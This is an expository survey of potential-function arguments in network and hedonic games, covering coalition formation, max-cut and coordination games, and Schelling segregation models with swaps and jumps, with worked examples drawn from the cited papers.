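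*Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games* (2015) gives a six-player example of the doubling. Players *a*, *b* and *d* form one coalition, with utilities 0, 5 and 5. Players *c*, *e* and *f* form another, with utilities −1, 1 and 4, so *c* and *e* value each other at −2, *c* and *f* at 1, and *e* and *f* at 3. If *c* leaves to be alone, it gains 1, *e* gains 2 and *f* loses 1. The other players together therefore also gain 1, and total utility rises from 14 to 16. An improving move can hurt individual players without ever reducing the combined utility of everyone other than the mover.

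*Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* (2018) extends the argument from pairs to larger sets. Every set of agents has a value, which each of its members receives if the whole set is in one coalition. Adding up the values of all such sets, once per set, and reversing the sign gives a potential. This potential is no longer a fixed fraction of total cost, since total cost counts a pair twice and a trio three times. A stable partition still exists, but the partition that minimises the potential may not be the best for the agents as a whole.

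When coalition sizes are limited, the lemma rules out only moves that end in a permitted arrangement, because the minimiser has the smallest potential only among those. According to *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes* (2025), the partition with the highest welfare is stable under symmetric values if moves must respect the limits, but a looser rule on moves can destroy stability. Suppose there are four agents and coalitions must have two or three members, so the agents must form two pairs. One popular agent and each of the others value each other at 1, and all other values are zero. If agents may leave a coalition that then becomes too small, either member of the other pair will want to join the popular agent, so no partition is stable.

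### Choosing sides

The same argument applies to agents who stay at their nodes and choose actions, because a pair's term can depend on the two agents' actions. *Computing better approximate pure Nash equilibria in cut games via semidefinite programming* (Caragiannis and Jiang, 2022) describes the max-cut game, in which each agent picks one of two sides and its utility is the total weight of its edges to agents on the opposite side. Maximising this utility is the same as minimising the total weight of the agent's edges to neighbours on its own side, so all the agents are rebels. The potential to be minimised is the total weight of the edges within the two sides.

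An equilibrium is therefore a cut that no single agent can improve by switching, although finding one can be hard. If some agents cannot switch, the same function is still a potential for the rest, and one can omit edges between two fixed agents because their contribution never changes.

At an equilibrium, at least half the weight of each agent's edges crosses the cut, since otherwise the agent would switch sides. At least half of the total weight therefore crosses, so the best cut has at most twice the weight of any equilibrium cut. *Assignment Games with Conflicts* (2013) notes that the price of anarchy, the ratio of the best cut's weight to the worst equilibrium's, is 2. A ring of four nodes with equal edge weights reaches this bound. If nodes 1 and 2 choose left and nodes 3 and 4 choose right, two edges cross and no agent gains by switching, but all four would cross if the nodes alternated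 sides.

### Choosing the same as one's neighbours

In a coordination game, all agents are conformists. In *Coordination Games on Graphs*, Apt, de Keijzer and colleagues (2015) give each agent its own list of available colours and a payoff equal to the number of neighbours who choose the same colour. The number of edges whose ends have different colours is still an exact potential when agents have different lists.

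A potential of the same form gives no comparable guarantee about the quality of equilibria here. Suppose every agent can choose either a common colour or a private colour that nobody else has. If all choose their private colours, every payoff is zero and no agent can gain by switching alone, although every edge would match if all chose the common colour. The price of anarchy is therefore infinite on any graph with an edge. In the max-cut game, an agent who switches sides cuts every edge to a neighbour who was on its side. In the colouring game with more than two colours, there may be no single colour that matches all the neighbours an agent currently differs from.

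Agents could escape the bad equilibrium by switching together. Suppose a group of agents change colour at once and every member gains. The sum of their gains counts each new match inside the group twice, but that match lowers the potential, which is the number of mismatched edges, by only 1. Two agents gain at least 2 between them and at most one edge joins them, so the potential falls by at least 1. Apt and colleagues conclude that every such game has an arrangement in which no single agent can gain by switching and no pair can both gain by switching together. Three agents who are all neighbours gain at least 3 between them, but three edges join them, so the potential may not fall. The paper gives a game with ten agents and four colours in which, whatever the arrangement, the members of some group of three or fewer can all gain by switching.

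When edge weights are unequal, two agents can both gain by moving together while the total weight of matching edges falls. If each gives up a match worth 3 to match the other on an edge worth 4, each gains 1, but the total falls by 2. *Can Selfish Groups be Self-Enforcing?* (Ducoffe, Mazauric and Chaintreau, 2012) studies agents who join groups under symmetric weights. An arrangement that is stable against moves by single agents always exists, but the paper gives a game in which no arrangement is stable against moves by both single agents and pairs. The game uses weights of 2, 3 and 4, and some pairs refuse to share a group.

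In *Structured Coordination Games on Planar Graphs*, McAlister (2026) interprets the potential geometrically when all agents have the same colours available. The colours divide the agents into groups, and the potential counts the edges between groups. A minimum cut is a division into a given number of groups with as few of these edges as possible. A minimum cut in which every group has at least two agents is an equilibrium, because an agent who joins another group leaves the number of groups unchanged and so cannot reduce the count. An agent alone in its group could reduce the count by joining a neighbour's group, but this would leave one group fewer, so the definition of a minimum cut does not rule it out.

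A planar graph can be drawn flat without any edges crossing. One can picture its agents as countries on a map, with a stretch of shared border for each edge. The stretches between countries of different colours form a boundary, and the potential is the number of stretches in it. McAlister considers ways to redraw this boundary around one country at a time, under rules that keep it free of loose ends and preserve certain connections. If no permitted redrawing shortens the boundary, the corresponding colouring is an equilibrium. But an equilibrium can also have a boundary that a permitted redrawing would shorten, because some permitted redrawings do not correspond to any one agent's change of colour.

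### Choosing how much to do

Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, apply the method to agents who each choose a level of activity xᵢ ≥ 0. One of their examples is research that benefits neighbouring firms, so each firm does less when its neighbours do more. Agent i's best level is max(0, 1 − δ Σⱼ xⱼ), where the sum is over i's neighbours. The parameter δ, between 0 and 1, measures how well a neighbour's activity substitutes for the agent's own.

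A cost function that leads to this behaviour is

cᵢ = ½xᵢ² − xᵢ + δxᵢ × (the sum of the neighbours' levels).

The first two terms depend only on the agent's own level, and each neighbour *j* adds a symmetric term δxᵢxⱼ. Counting everything once gives an exact potential:

Φ = Σᵢ (½xᵢ² − xᵢ) + δ Σ xᵢxⱼ, where the second sum runs over the edges.

Other games with the same best levels have the same equilibria, so this potential locates theirs too, even if their payoffs are quite different.

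If Φ curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl, it has one lowest point and the game has one equilibrium. Whether Φ has this shape depends on the network matrix *G*, which has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 for every other pair. A number λ is an eigenvalue of *G* if the agents' actions can be changed, not all by zero, so that at every node the neighbours' changes add up to λ times the agent's own. In the direction of these changes, the curvature of Φ is proportional to 1 + δλ. The lowest eigenvalue, λmin, is negative on any network with an edge. Φ curves upwards in every direction exactly when 1 + δλmin is positive, or |λmin| < 1/δ. Bramoullé and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is then unique.

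Two networks of six agents with three neighbours each show what the eigenvalue measures. In the first, the agents form two sides of three, and each agent's neighbours are the three agents on the other side. The second is a prism, made of two triangles with edges between their matching corners. In both, everyone choosing 1/(1 + 3δ) is an equilibrium. If every level on one side of the two-sided network rises slightly and every level on the other side falls by the same amount, the total change in the levels of each agent's neighbours is −3 times the agent's own change, so λ is −3. The agent's best level moves in the same direction as its own change, by 3δ times as much, so the disturbance grows if δ is above ⅓. In the prism, some of an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, which dampens the response. Its lowest eigenvalue is −2, and the equal levels remain stable until δ reaches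 ½.

An equilibrium is stable if levels return to it after any small disturbance, as agents continuously adjust towards their best levels. Bramoullé and colleagues show that the stable equilibria are the strict local minimisers of Φ. Other equilibria can be saddle points, where no agent can lower Φ alone but several could lower it together. If the inactive agents, those with levels of zero, would stay inactive after a small disturbance, an equilibrium is stable if and only if the lowest eigenvalue of the network among the active agents has an absolute value below 1/δ.

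Four agents in a row illustrate this. The network's lowest eigenvalue is about −1.618, so there is only one equilibrium when δ is below about 0.618. At δ = 0.8 there are three. In one, all four agents are active, with the end agents choosing about 0.86 and the middle two about 0.17. This equilibrium is a saddle point, with Φ at about −1.03. In the other two, one end agent chooses 1, its neighbour chooses 0, and the remaining pair choose about 0.56 each. Both of these are stable, with Φ at about −1.06. In general, when |λmin| exceeds 1/δ, every stable equilibrium has at least one inactive agent, even on networks where all the agents' positions are alike.

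### When the two ends of an edge disagree

All these potentials depend on symmetry. Without it, even a game with two agents can have no equilibrium, as Bullinger and Suksompong show with agents A and B on a path of four nodes. A wants to be as close to B as possible, while B wants to be as far from A as possible. If they are not neighbours, A gains by jumping next to B, and once they are, B gains by jumping to an end of the path that is at least two steps from A. One of them therefore always has an improving move.

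For example, start with A at node 2 and B at node 1. B jumps to node 4, A follows to node 3, B jumps back to node 1, and A returns to node 2, completing an improvement cycle. If A and B care equally strongly about the distance, each move changes their costs by equal and opposite amounts, so total cost stays constant, as in the game between a rebel and a conformist. With symmetric values, each move would change total cost by twice the change in the mover's own cost.

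The length of the path matters because on a path of three nodes, A can sit in the middle, next to both other nodes, and B cannot do better by moving. Bullinger and Suksompong's example works on any connected graph with two nodes at least three steps apart.

The argument can also fail when two agents like each other to different degrees. Bogomolnaia and Jackson found additively separable games in which liking is always mutual but no partition is Nash stable. Vanelli and colleagues study agents with two actions, where some links reward matching and others reward differing. They prove that an exact potential exists if and only if the network is undirected, so that influence is equal in both directions. Apt, Simon and Wojtczak (2019), in *Coordination Games on Weighted Directed Graphs*, find that a coordination game with one-way influence can have no equilibrium, even though every agent wants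 to match.

Some one-sided games are nevertheless stable. Bullinger and Suksompong give the example of a research conference where junior researchers want to be near senior ones, who do not care where the juniors are. Suppose nobody dislikes anyone and the agents can be ordered so that each cares only about agents before it. The first agent cares about nobody and never moves. The second cares at most about the first, so it makes only finitely many improving jumps. Once the agents before it have stopped moving, each later agent also makes only finitely many. Every sequence of improving jumps therefore ends, so a generalised ordinal potential exists even though the agents' values are not symmetric.

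## Segregation by swapping homes

In Schelling's model, agents care about the share of their neighbours who are like them. Two agents joined by an edge can therefore incur different costs from it, so half the total cost is no longer an exact potential.

The number of unlike edges can still be a generalised ordinal potential, which only has to fall with every improving move. This is simplest to check when every node holds an agent and agents move by swapping. Whether every improving swap lowers the count then depends on how tolerant the agents are and how much the degrees of the two agents' nodes differ.

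### How a swap changes the count

Suppose there are only two types of agent, red and blue, and a red agent at node *u* swaps places with a blue agent at node *v*. Node *u* has *d* neighbours, of whom *a* are red. Node *v* has *D* neighbours, of whom *b* are blue. Let *e* be 1 if the two agents are neighbours and 0 otherwise.

Before the swap, *u* has *d* − *a* unlike edges. Afterwards it holds a blue agent, who is unlike the *a* red neighbours and also unlike the red agent now at *v*, if the two are neighbours. So *u* ends up with *a* + *e* unlike edges. In the same way, *v* goes from *D* − *b* unlike edges to *b* + *e*. An edge between the swappers is unlike both before and after, so counting it at both nodes does not affect the difference:

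change in unlike edges = 2(*a* + *b* + *e*) − *d* − *D*.

### Tolerant agents on any graph

Chauhan and colleagues proved that if the tolerance threshold τ is at most ½, the number of unlike edges is a potential on every graph. An agent whose share of like neighbours has reached τ has zero cost and cannot gain from a swap. Both swappers must therefore have a share below τ, and hence below ½, so *a* < *d*/2 and *b* < *D*/2. If they are not neighbours, the swap changes the number of unlike edges by (2*a* − *d*) + (2*b* − *D*). Both terms are negative, so the number falls.

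When a node changes colour, its unlike edges become like edges and vice versa. A discontented agent with a threshold of ½ or less has more unlike neighbours than like ones, so its node has fewer unlike edges after the change.

The published proof does not treat swappers who are neighbours separately, but one more step covers them. Since 2*a* − *d* and 2*b* − *D* are negative whole numbers, their sum is at most −2. The term 2*e* adds 2, so the count cannot rise, and it stays the same only if *d* = 2*a* + 1 and *D* = 2*b* + 1. Then the red agent would have *D* − *b* − 1 = *b* red neighbours at *v*, which is the share the blue agent had there. The blue agent would likewise get the red agent's old share, so they cannot both gain.

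The theorem applies even to the ten-node tree on which Agarwal and colleagues found no equilibrium. If those agents were content once half their neighbours were like them, every sequence of improving swaps would end.

The result fails if agents also have favourite nodes. Chauhan and colleagues give an example with τ = 0.3 in which two agents share a favourite node. One lives there, but both its neighbours are unlike it. The other lives farther away and is content, since six of its eight neighbours are like it. If they swap, the content agent reaches its favourite node and stays content, while the displaced agent's share of like neighbours rises from 0 to ¼. Both agents gain, but the number of unlike edges rises from four to six.

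### Regular graphs and total utility

On a regular graph, the count of unlike edges works as a potential for every threshold. With *d* = *D*, the red agent has *d* − *b* − *e* red neighbours after the swap, which is more than before exactly when *a* + *b* + *e* < *d*. The blue agent has *d* − *a* − *e* blue neighbours, which is an increase under the same condition. The count changes by 2(*a* + *b* + *e* − *d*), so it falls by at least two whenever the swappers gain. This is Chauhan and colleagues' second theorem.

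Because the two conditions coincide, one swapper's share of like neighbours cannot rise unless the other's does too. The model can therefore include favourite nodes again, provided everyone has the same favourite. Two agents who trade places cannot both get closer to the same node, so at least one must gain a larger share of like neighbours, and the count falls. When favourites differ, two content agents may swap just to get closer to their favourite nodes. In that case Chauhan and colleagues prove convergence on regular graphs for thresholds of at least ½, and for lower thresholds only on a ring.

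For agents without a threshold, the number of unlike edges also measures welfare. On a regular graph, total cost is 2/*d* times this number, so the arrangement with the fewest unlike edges has the highest total utility. This arrangement also minimises a potential, so it is an equilibrium and the price of stability is 1. Bilò and colleagues credit this result to Agarwal and colleagues. An improving swap lowers the number of unlike edges by *d* times the two swappers' combined gain, and total cost by twice that gain. Similarly, when payoffs add up over pairs, a single agent's improving move lowers total cost by twice that agent's gain.

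With a threshold, fewer unlike edges need not mean higher welfare, because an agent's cost stops falling once its share reaches τ. On the ring of eight, B B R R B B R R has twice as many unlike edges as B B B B R R R R, but if τ is ½, every agent in both arrangements has zero cost. Fewer unlike edges also need not mean higher welfare on irregular graphs, where an unlike edge between nodes of degrees *d* and *D* adds 1/*d* + 1/*D* to total cost. Some unlike edges therefore add more than others, so the arrangement with the fewest need not have the lowest total cost.

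### When the two nodes have different degrees

Chauhan and colleagues also show that the count can rise on an irregular graph if agents are demanding. Suppose τ is 6/7. A red agent with seven neighbours, five of them red, swaps with a blue agent whose two neighbours are both red. The red agent's share rises from 5/7 to 1 and the blue agent's from 0 to 2/7. The swap raises the total number of unlike edges at the two nodes from four to five.

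How far the count can rise depends on the gap between the two degrees. Bilò and colleagues proved a lemma about this that covers any number of types. Let *v* be the node with the larger degree and let *g* = *D* − *d* be the gap. Suppose *p* of *u*'s neighbours and *q* of *v*'s neighbours are neither red nor blue. Edges to these agents are unlike before and after the swap, so

change in unlike edges = 2(*a* + *b* + *e*) + *p* + *q* − *d* − *D*.

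After the swap, the red agent has *D* − *b* − *q* − *e* red neighbours and the blue agent has *d* − *a* − *p* − *e* blue ones. Both gain only if

*a*/*d* < (*D* − *b* − *q* − *e*)/*D* and *b*/*D* < (*d* − *a* − *p* − *e*)/*d*.

Multiplying both inequalities by *dD*, writing *D* − *g* for *d* where it multiplies *b*, *q* or *e* in the first and *b* in the second, and dividing by *D* gives

*a* + *b* + *e* + *q* < *d* + *g*(*b* + *q* + *e*)/*D*,

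*a* + *b* + *e* + *p* < *d* + *gb*/*D*.

*b*, *q* and *e* count different neighbours of *v*, so *b* + *q* + *e* is at most *D*. Both right-hand sides are therefore at most *d* + *g*. The left-hand sides are whole numbers, so each is at most *d* + *g* − 1. Adding them shows that 2(*a* + *b* + *e*) + *p* + *q* is at most 2*d* + 2*g* − 2. Since *d* + *D* = 2*d* + *g*, the change in unlike edges is at most *g* − 2.

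An improving swap thus reduces the number of unlike edges by at least two if the degrees are equal, and by at least one if they differ by one. If they differ by two, the number never increases but may stay the same. Bilò and colleagues state the lemma for these three cases. If the degrees differ by more than two, the number can increase.

Three swaps show that the bound is exact for gaps of one, two and three. In each, a red agent on a node of degree one has a blue neighbour. The red agent trades places with a second blue agent, who has exactly one red neighbour. The swaps differ only in the degree of the second blue agent's node.

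| Degree of the blue agent's node | Blue agent's share of like neighbours | Red agent's share of like neighbours | Unlike edges at the two nodes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ½ → 1 | 0 → ½ | 2 → 1 | −1 |
| 3 | ⅔ → 1 | 0 → ⅓ | 2 → 2 | 0 |
| 4 | ¾ → 1 | 0 → ¼ | 2 → 3 | +1 |

The blue agent always loses its one unlike edge, and so does the node of degree one. The red agent gains a red neighbour each time, but also one, two or three blue ones.

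It follows that on almost regular graphs, such as a row of houses, the number of unlike edges is a potential for any threshold and any number of types. Each improving swap removes at least one unlike edge, so the number of improving swaps is at most the number of edges. This guarantee does not extend to graphs whose degrees differ by two, since the ten-node tree without an equilibrium has nodes of degree one and three. On that tree, no improving swap increases the number of unlike edges, but agents can keep making improving swaps forever without changing it.

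### Grids with four neighbours

A rectangular grid with at least three rows and three columns also has a gap of two, since its degrees range from two at the corners to four at the inner nodes. Bilò and colleagues show that any sequence of improving swaps on it nevertheless ends.

Only a swap between a corner and an inner node can leave the count unchanged. The algebra above shows that in such a swap more than half of the inner agent's four neighbours are of its own type. If all four were, the agent could not gain by moving, so exactly three are. To improve on ¾ at the corner, it needs both neighbours there to be of its type, so the corner agent had no neighbours of its own type.

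After the swap, the corner's new occupant has only like neighbours, so the corner cannot be part of another swap until one of those neighbours changes colour. The neighbours are border nodes, and their degree of three differs by at most one from every other degree on the grid, so any improving swap that changes their colour lowers the count. Between any two swaps at the same corner that leave the count level, another swap must therefore lower it. A grid has four corners, so the count can stay level for at most four swaps in a row.

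The argument would fail on the ten-node tree because a leaf's only neighbour there has degree three. That neighbour can change colour in a level swap, so the leaf can take part in another level swap without the count dropping first.

### Grids with eight neighbours

If diagonal cells are also neighbours, corner nodes have degree three, other border nodes have degree five and inner nodes have degree eight. A swap can then raise the number of edges between unlike agents by up to three. Suppose an inner agent with seven like neighbours swaps with an unlike corner agent who has no like neighbours. The inner agent's share of like neighbours rises from ⅞ to 1 and the corner agent's from 0 to ⅛, while the number of unlike edges at the two nodes rises from four to seven.

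Bilò and colleagues found an improvement cycle on this grid, so no other function can replace the count as a potential. The cycle involves a corner, a border node beside it and two inner nodes. At the start, the corner and border agents belong to one type and the two inner agents to the other.

1. The border agent swaps with one inner agent. Its share rises from 3/5 to 5/8 and the inner agent's from 3/8 to 2/5. The count falls by one.
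2. The corner agent swaps with the other inner agent. Its share rises from 1/3 to 3/8 and the inner agent's from 5/8 to 2/3. The count rises by one.

The colours at the four nodes are now the reverse of what they were. Two more swaps with the same shares restore the original pattern, so the cycle can repeat.

An equilibrium still exists on this grid when there are two types, although agents may not reach it by improving swaps. If the minority has at least 2m − 1 agents, where m is the length of the grid's shorter side, one can build an equilibrium by placing them in rows along that side, starting from a corner. For smaller minorities, Bilò and colleagues construct other shapes, many of them roughly triangular blocks in a corner.

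Improving swaps must end if there are two types and only neighbours may swap. After a local swap, the two agents are still neighbours and still unlike each other, so an inner agent who moves to a corner has at most two like neighbours out of three. It gains only if its old share was below ⅔, which means it had at most five like neighbours out of eight. When distant agents swap, it could have had seven. If it had five and the corner agent had none, the number of unlike neighbouring pairs changes by 2(0 + 5 + 1) − 3 − 8 = +1. An inner agent who gains by moving to the border had at most six like neighbours, and the largest possible change is again +1. Every other improving local swap between an inner node and the border or a corner lowers the count. One between a corner and a border node may leave it unchanged.

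Bilò and colleagues add a tie-breaker to show that these rises cannot go on forever. They compare arrangements first by the number of unlike edges and break ties by the number of agents with no like neighbour, where fewer is better. This pair of numbers is not a potential, because a single swap can still make it worse. But after a swap that raises the count, the agent who moved to the corner or border has only like neighbours apart from the agent it replaced. Those neighbours must change colour before the count can rise again through the same node. Bilò and colleagues check the possible surroundings case by case and find that the swaps needed for this change always improve the pair by more than the first swap worsened it. Every sequence of local improving swaps is therefore finite, so a generalised ordinal potential exists even though neither the count nor the pair is one.

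Restricting swaps to neighbours also gives every tree an equilibrium. One can fill the tree from the leaves upwards, one colour at a time, filling each node only after everything below it. If a parent and child then have different colours, the parent's colour appears nowhere in the child's subtree. The parent agent would have no neighbour of its own colour in the child's place, so it refuses to swap.

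Allowing only neighbours to swap can lower total utility in the worst equilibrium, because agents can get stuck in arrangements that a distant swap would improve. On four-neighbour grids with two types and at least two agents of each, the best total utility is at most twice that of the worst equilibrium when any two agents may swap. When only neighbours may swap, the worst-case ratio is between about 2½ and 3, depending on the size of the grid.

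### Types on a scale

Households may care about differences of degree, such as income, rather than group membership. *Schelling Games with Continuous Types* (Bilò, Bilò and colleagues, 2023) gives each agent a number between 0 and 1 as its type. The distance between two agents is the difference between their numbers. The paper considers three cost functions.

In the first, an agent's cost is its average distance from its neighbours, and the potential is the sum of these distances over all edges. If every node has *d* neighbours, an agent's cost is 1/*d* times the sum of the distances along its edges. A swap changes the distances only along the two swappers' edges, so when both their costs fall, the potential falls by *d* times their combined gain. The potential also equals *d*/2 times the total cost, so the arrangement that minimises it is again both an equilibrium and the best arrangement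 for the agents as a whole. If all types are 0 or 1, the potential is the number of edges that join unlike agents.

In the second cost function, neighbours within some cutoff distance are friends, and an agent's cost is the share of its neighbours who are not friends. Friendship need not be transitive: with a cutoff of 0.2, an agent at 0.4 is a friend of agents at 0.2 and 0.6, who are not friends of each other. The degree-gap lemma's method therefore fails, because it works out what a newcomer will find at a node from what its predecessor had there. A different argument works on almost regular graphs. Suppose the degrees are *d* and *d* + 1. An agent who moves to the larger neighbourhood and gets a larger share of friends must have more friends than before. An agent who improves its share by moving to the smaller one must have at least as many friends as before, because with even one fewer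 its share would be no larger. The number of edges between friends therefore rises by at least one, and the number of edges between non-friends, which is the potential to be minimised, falls. This proof relies on the number of friends being whole, and for average distance the paper proves the finite improvement property only on regular graphs.

The third cost is the distance to an agent's most different neighbour, and with this cost a potential exists on every graph. The potential is the list of all agents' costs from highest to lowest. One list ranks below another if it has the smaller number at the first place where they differ. For example, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 ranks below 0.6, 0.5, 0.2, even though its sum is larger. Let *M* be the higher of the two swappers' costs before an improving swap. If another agent's cost rises, its most different neighbour must now be one of the swappers. The agent's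 new cost is the distance between the two, so it is at most that swapper's new cost, which is below *M* because the swap lowered the swapper's cost. Every cost that rises therefore stays below *M*, while at least one cost of *M* disappears, so the list drops in rank.

The ranking does not depend on the sum, so a low potential does not guarantee a low total cost. Under the third cost function, the total cost of even the best equilibrium can exceed the minimum by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of agents.

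The 2023 paper also compares the three cost functions in simulations on a 50 by 50 grid with opposite borders joined and eight neighbours per node. Agents started in random places and made random improving swaps until none remained. When each agent's cost depended on its most different neighbour, 99.8 per cent of neighbouring pairs ended up with types at most ½ apart, after about 16,500 swaps on average. With a cutoff of 0.2, the figure was 94.5 per cent, after about 1,900 swaps.

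### Coalitions on a line

de la Haye and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line*, apply the same three cost functions to agents who form coalitions, such as runners who train in groups and want partners of similar pace. As in other hedonic games, each coalition is a separate clique. The cliques may have very different sizes, so the gap between degrees can be large.

The gap does not matter here because agents in the same clique always have the same degree. Under the average-distance cost, each pair in a coalition of *s* agents adds its distance divided by *s* − 1 to both members' costs. A swap does not change coalition sizes, so these divisors stay fixed. By the same pairwise accounting as before, total cost falls by twice the swappers' combined gain, so total cost is a potential. The same reasoning covers the cutoff version, where each pair of non-friends counts as a distance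 of 1. For the most-different-partner version, the ranked list of costs is again a potential.

The price of stability is 1 for all three costs. For average distance and the cutoff, this follows from the potential, but the third cost needs a separate proof.

A coalition structure is sorted if no coalition contains two agents whose values lie on either side of the value of an agent in another coalition. Every sorted structure is stable against swaps, but the structure with the lowest total cost need not be sorted. The paper's example has nine agents with values 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3, in coalitions of four and five. Under average distance, the sorted division into {1, 1, 2, 2} and {2, 2, 2, 3, 3} has a total cost of 5⅔, while the division into {1, 1, 3, 3} and {2, 2, 2, 2, 2} has a total cost of 5⅓. Both divisions are stable against swaps, so agents who start from the sorted one stay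 there.

### Agents who prefer a mixed neighbourhood

Surveys suggest that many people do not want neighbours who are all like themselves. *Tolerance is Necessary for Stability* (Bilò, Bilò et al., 2022) cites a 1982 survey in the United States in which 54 per cent of Black respondents preferred a neighbourhood that was half Black and half white, and 14 per cent preferred an all-Black one. The paper's model has two types of agent. An agent's utility is highest when its own type makes up a share Λ of its neighbourhood, which includes the agent itself, and falls to zero at shares of 0 and 1.

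If Λ is at most ½ and the graph is almost regular, the potential is the number of like edges, the reverse of the earlier one. Two agents whose shares are both below Λ cannot both gain from a swap, because each would end up no better off than the agent it replaces. Where one agent's type is scarce, the other type is plentiful, so the newcomer ends up too far above its preferred share to do better than the agent who left. On almost regular graphs, a similar calculation rules out swaps between an agent below Λ and one above it.

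Both swappers must therefore start above Λ and end with a smaller share of their own type. On a regular graph, this happens only if *a* + *b* + *e* > *d*, the opposite of the condition for agents who want similar neighbours. By the same formula, the number of unlike edges rises by at least two. On almost regular graphs it rises by at least one, and the number of like edges falls by the same amount. If Λ is above ½, even a game on a ring can lack an equilibrium.

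On less regular graphs there may be no potential function, even when Λ is ½, but some equilibria are easy to construct. When Λ is ½, any arrangement in which no two blue agents are neighbours is stable. A red agent who swapped with a blue agent who is not a neighbour would have only red neighbours and a utility of zero. If the two are neighbours, the blue agent is at or below its preferred share, and the paper shows that they cannot both gain. On a tree, one can always place the smaller group in this way, so agents who want an even mix have an equilibrium on every tree. Agents who want as many similar neighbours as possible may have none.

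### Agents who seek variety

*Diversity-seeking swap games in networks* (Li, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) studies three kinds of agent that want neighbours unlike themselves. A variety-seeking agent's utility is the number of types other than its own among its neighbours. A difference-seeking agent's utility is the number of neighbours of a different type, and an agent with binary utility only wants at least one such neighbour. All three games have a potential on every graph, and Li and colleagues show that the number of swaps agents make before reaching an equilibrium is at most half the number of edges.

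The number of like edges works as the potential in all three, though this is least obvious in the variety-seeking case. Suppose a red agent and a blue agent who are not neighbours swap homes. Both value the presence of any other type equally, so if one node has more of these types around it, the swap helps the agent moving there and hurts the agent leaving. The two agents differ only in how they value red and blue neighbours. Having a red neighbour adds nothing to the red agent's utility but adds 1 to the blue agent's, and having a blue neighbour does the reverse.

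Each swapper must gain at least 1, so their combined gain is at least 2. This is possible only if the red agent leaves a node that has a red neighbour but no blue one, and the blue agent leaves a node that has a blue neighbour but no red one. Neither agent has a like neighbour after the swap, so the swap removes at least two like edges and creates none. If the two agents are neighbours, each still has the other as a neighbour after the swap, so their gains depend only on types other than red and blue. One agent can then gain only if the other loses, so neighbours never swap.

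For difference-seeking agents, each swapper gains at least one unlike neighbour, so at least two like edges become unlike. With binary utility, both swappers start with only like neighbours and end with only unlike ones. None of these arguments depends on the degrees, because none of the three utilities divides by the number of neighbours.

In any equilibrium of these games, the agents who have only neighbours of their own type all belong to the same type, because two such agents of different types would both gain by swapping homes. So with *t* types of equal size, at least (*t* − 1)/*t* of all agents have a neighbour of another type. In simulations on grids with opposite borders joined, the swaps largely removed segregation even when agents started in segregated neighbourhoods, but an even mix of types around each agent was harder to achieve.

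Narayanan, Opatrny and colleagues (2026) find that variety-seeking agents can cycle if they jump to empty nodes instead of swapping, although a potential function exists when there are only two types or exactly one empty node.

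## Segregation by moving into empty homes

A jump fills one node and empties another, whereas a swap leaves the same nodes occupied. After a jump, the mover may have more or fewer neighbours, the agents around its old home lose a neighbour, and those around its new home gain one. An agent's share of like neighbours can therefore rise because it has more like neighbours or because it has fewer unlike ones, and either can happen without the other.

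In *Network Allocation Games with Anonymous Preferences* (2026), agents care only about how many neighbours they have. If everyone wants as many neighbours as possible, every improving jump gives the mover more of them. The number of edges with an agent at both ends rises, so the number of edges with an empty end falls and is a potential. If everyone wants as few neighbours as possible, the number of edges with an agent at both ends is a potential instead. But if agents want a particular number of neighbours, there may be no stable arrangement, even if they can jump only to adjacent nodes. The paper gives an example with three agents who each want exactly one neighbour.

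In segregation games, agents care about both the number and types of their neighbours. A potential for these games therefore has to give some weight to edges that lead to empty nodes.

### The weight of an edge with an empty end

Suppose an edge weighs 0 if it joins two friends, 1 if it joins two enemies, and *c* if at least one of its ends is empty. As before, friendship only has to be mutual. Let Φ be the total weight of all edges.

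An agent jumps from a node where it has *f* friends and *e* enemies to one where it has *f′* and *e′*. At the old node, *f* edges go from 0 to *c*, and *e* edges go from 1 to *c*. At the new node, *f′* edges go from *c* to 0, and *e′* edges go from *c* to 1. Edges to other empty nodes still weigh *c*. If the old and new nodes are neighbours, the edge between them has one empty end both before and after the jump, so it also weighs *c* throughout. The total change is

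ΔΦ = (1 − *c*)(*e′* − *e*) − *c*(*f′* − *f*).

With weight *c*, one friend therefore makes up for *c*/(1 − *c*) enemies. Φ is an exact potential for agents whose cost is (1 − *c*)*e* − *cf*, which is a case of the friends-and-enemies game above. For agents who care about their share of friends, the number of enemies that one friend makes up for is not fixed. Φ is a generalised ordinal potential for these agents only if *c* can be chosen so that Φ falls with every jump that raises the mover's share of friends.

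The row of five houses shows what happens when *c* is too low or too high. In the first arrangement, three edges join enemies and one leads to the empty house, so Φ is 3 + *c*.

| Houses 1 to 5 | Φ with *c* = 0 | Φ with *c* = ⅔ | Φ with *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, blue, red, blue, empty | 3 | 3⅔ | 4 |
| red, empty, red, blue, blue | 1 | 2⅓ | 3 |
| empty, red, red, blue, blue | 1 | 1⅔ | 2 |
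| red, red, empty, blue, blue | 0 | 1⅓ | 2 |

With *c* = 0, friends have no value and Φ is the number of unlike edges, which the second jump does not lower. With *c* = 1, enemies do no harm, so Φ does not change in the third jump, where the mover keeps its one friend and leaves its one enemy. With *c* = ⅔, every jump lowers Φ.

### Rows and rings

Elkind and colleagues use the weight ⅔ to prove that every sequence of improving jumps ends if no node has more than two neighbours, which means the graph consists of rows, rings and single nodes. They state the potential as a quantity to be maximised, with weights of 1, 0 and ⅓. The proof bounds the change in potential separately at the mover's old and new nodes.

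The mover must have at least one friend at the new node, since otherwise its utility there would be zero and it would not have moved.

- If the node has one edge, that edge now leads to a friend. Its weight falls from ⅔ to 0.
- If the node has two edges, they weighed 4/3 together while the node was empty. They now weigh 1 if they lead to a friend and an enemy, ⅔ if they lead to a friend and an empty node, and 0 if they lead to two friends. The weight therefore falls by at least ⅓.

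At the old node, the mover cannot have had friends and no enemies, since its utility would already have been 1.

- If the node has no edges, nothing changes.
- If it has one edge, that edge led to an enemy or an empty node and weighed at least ⅔. It now weighs ⅔, so the weight does not rise.
- If it has two edges, they weighed at least 1 together. They now weigh 4/3, so the weight rises by at most ⅓.

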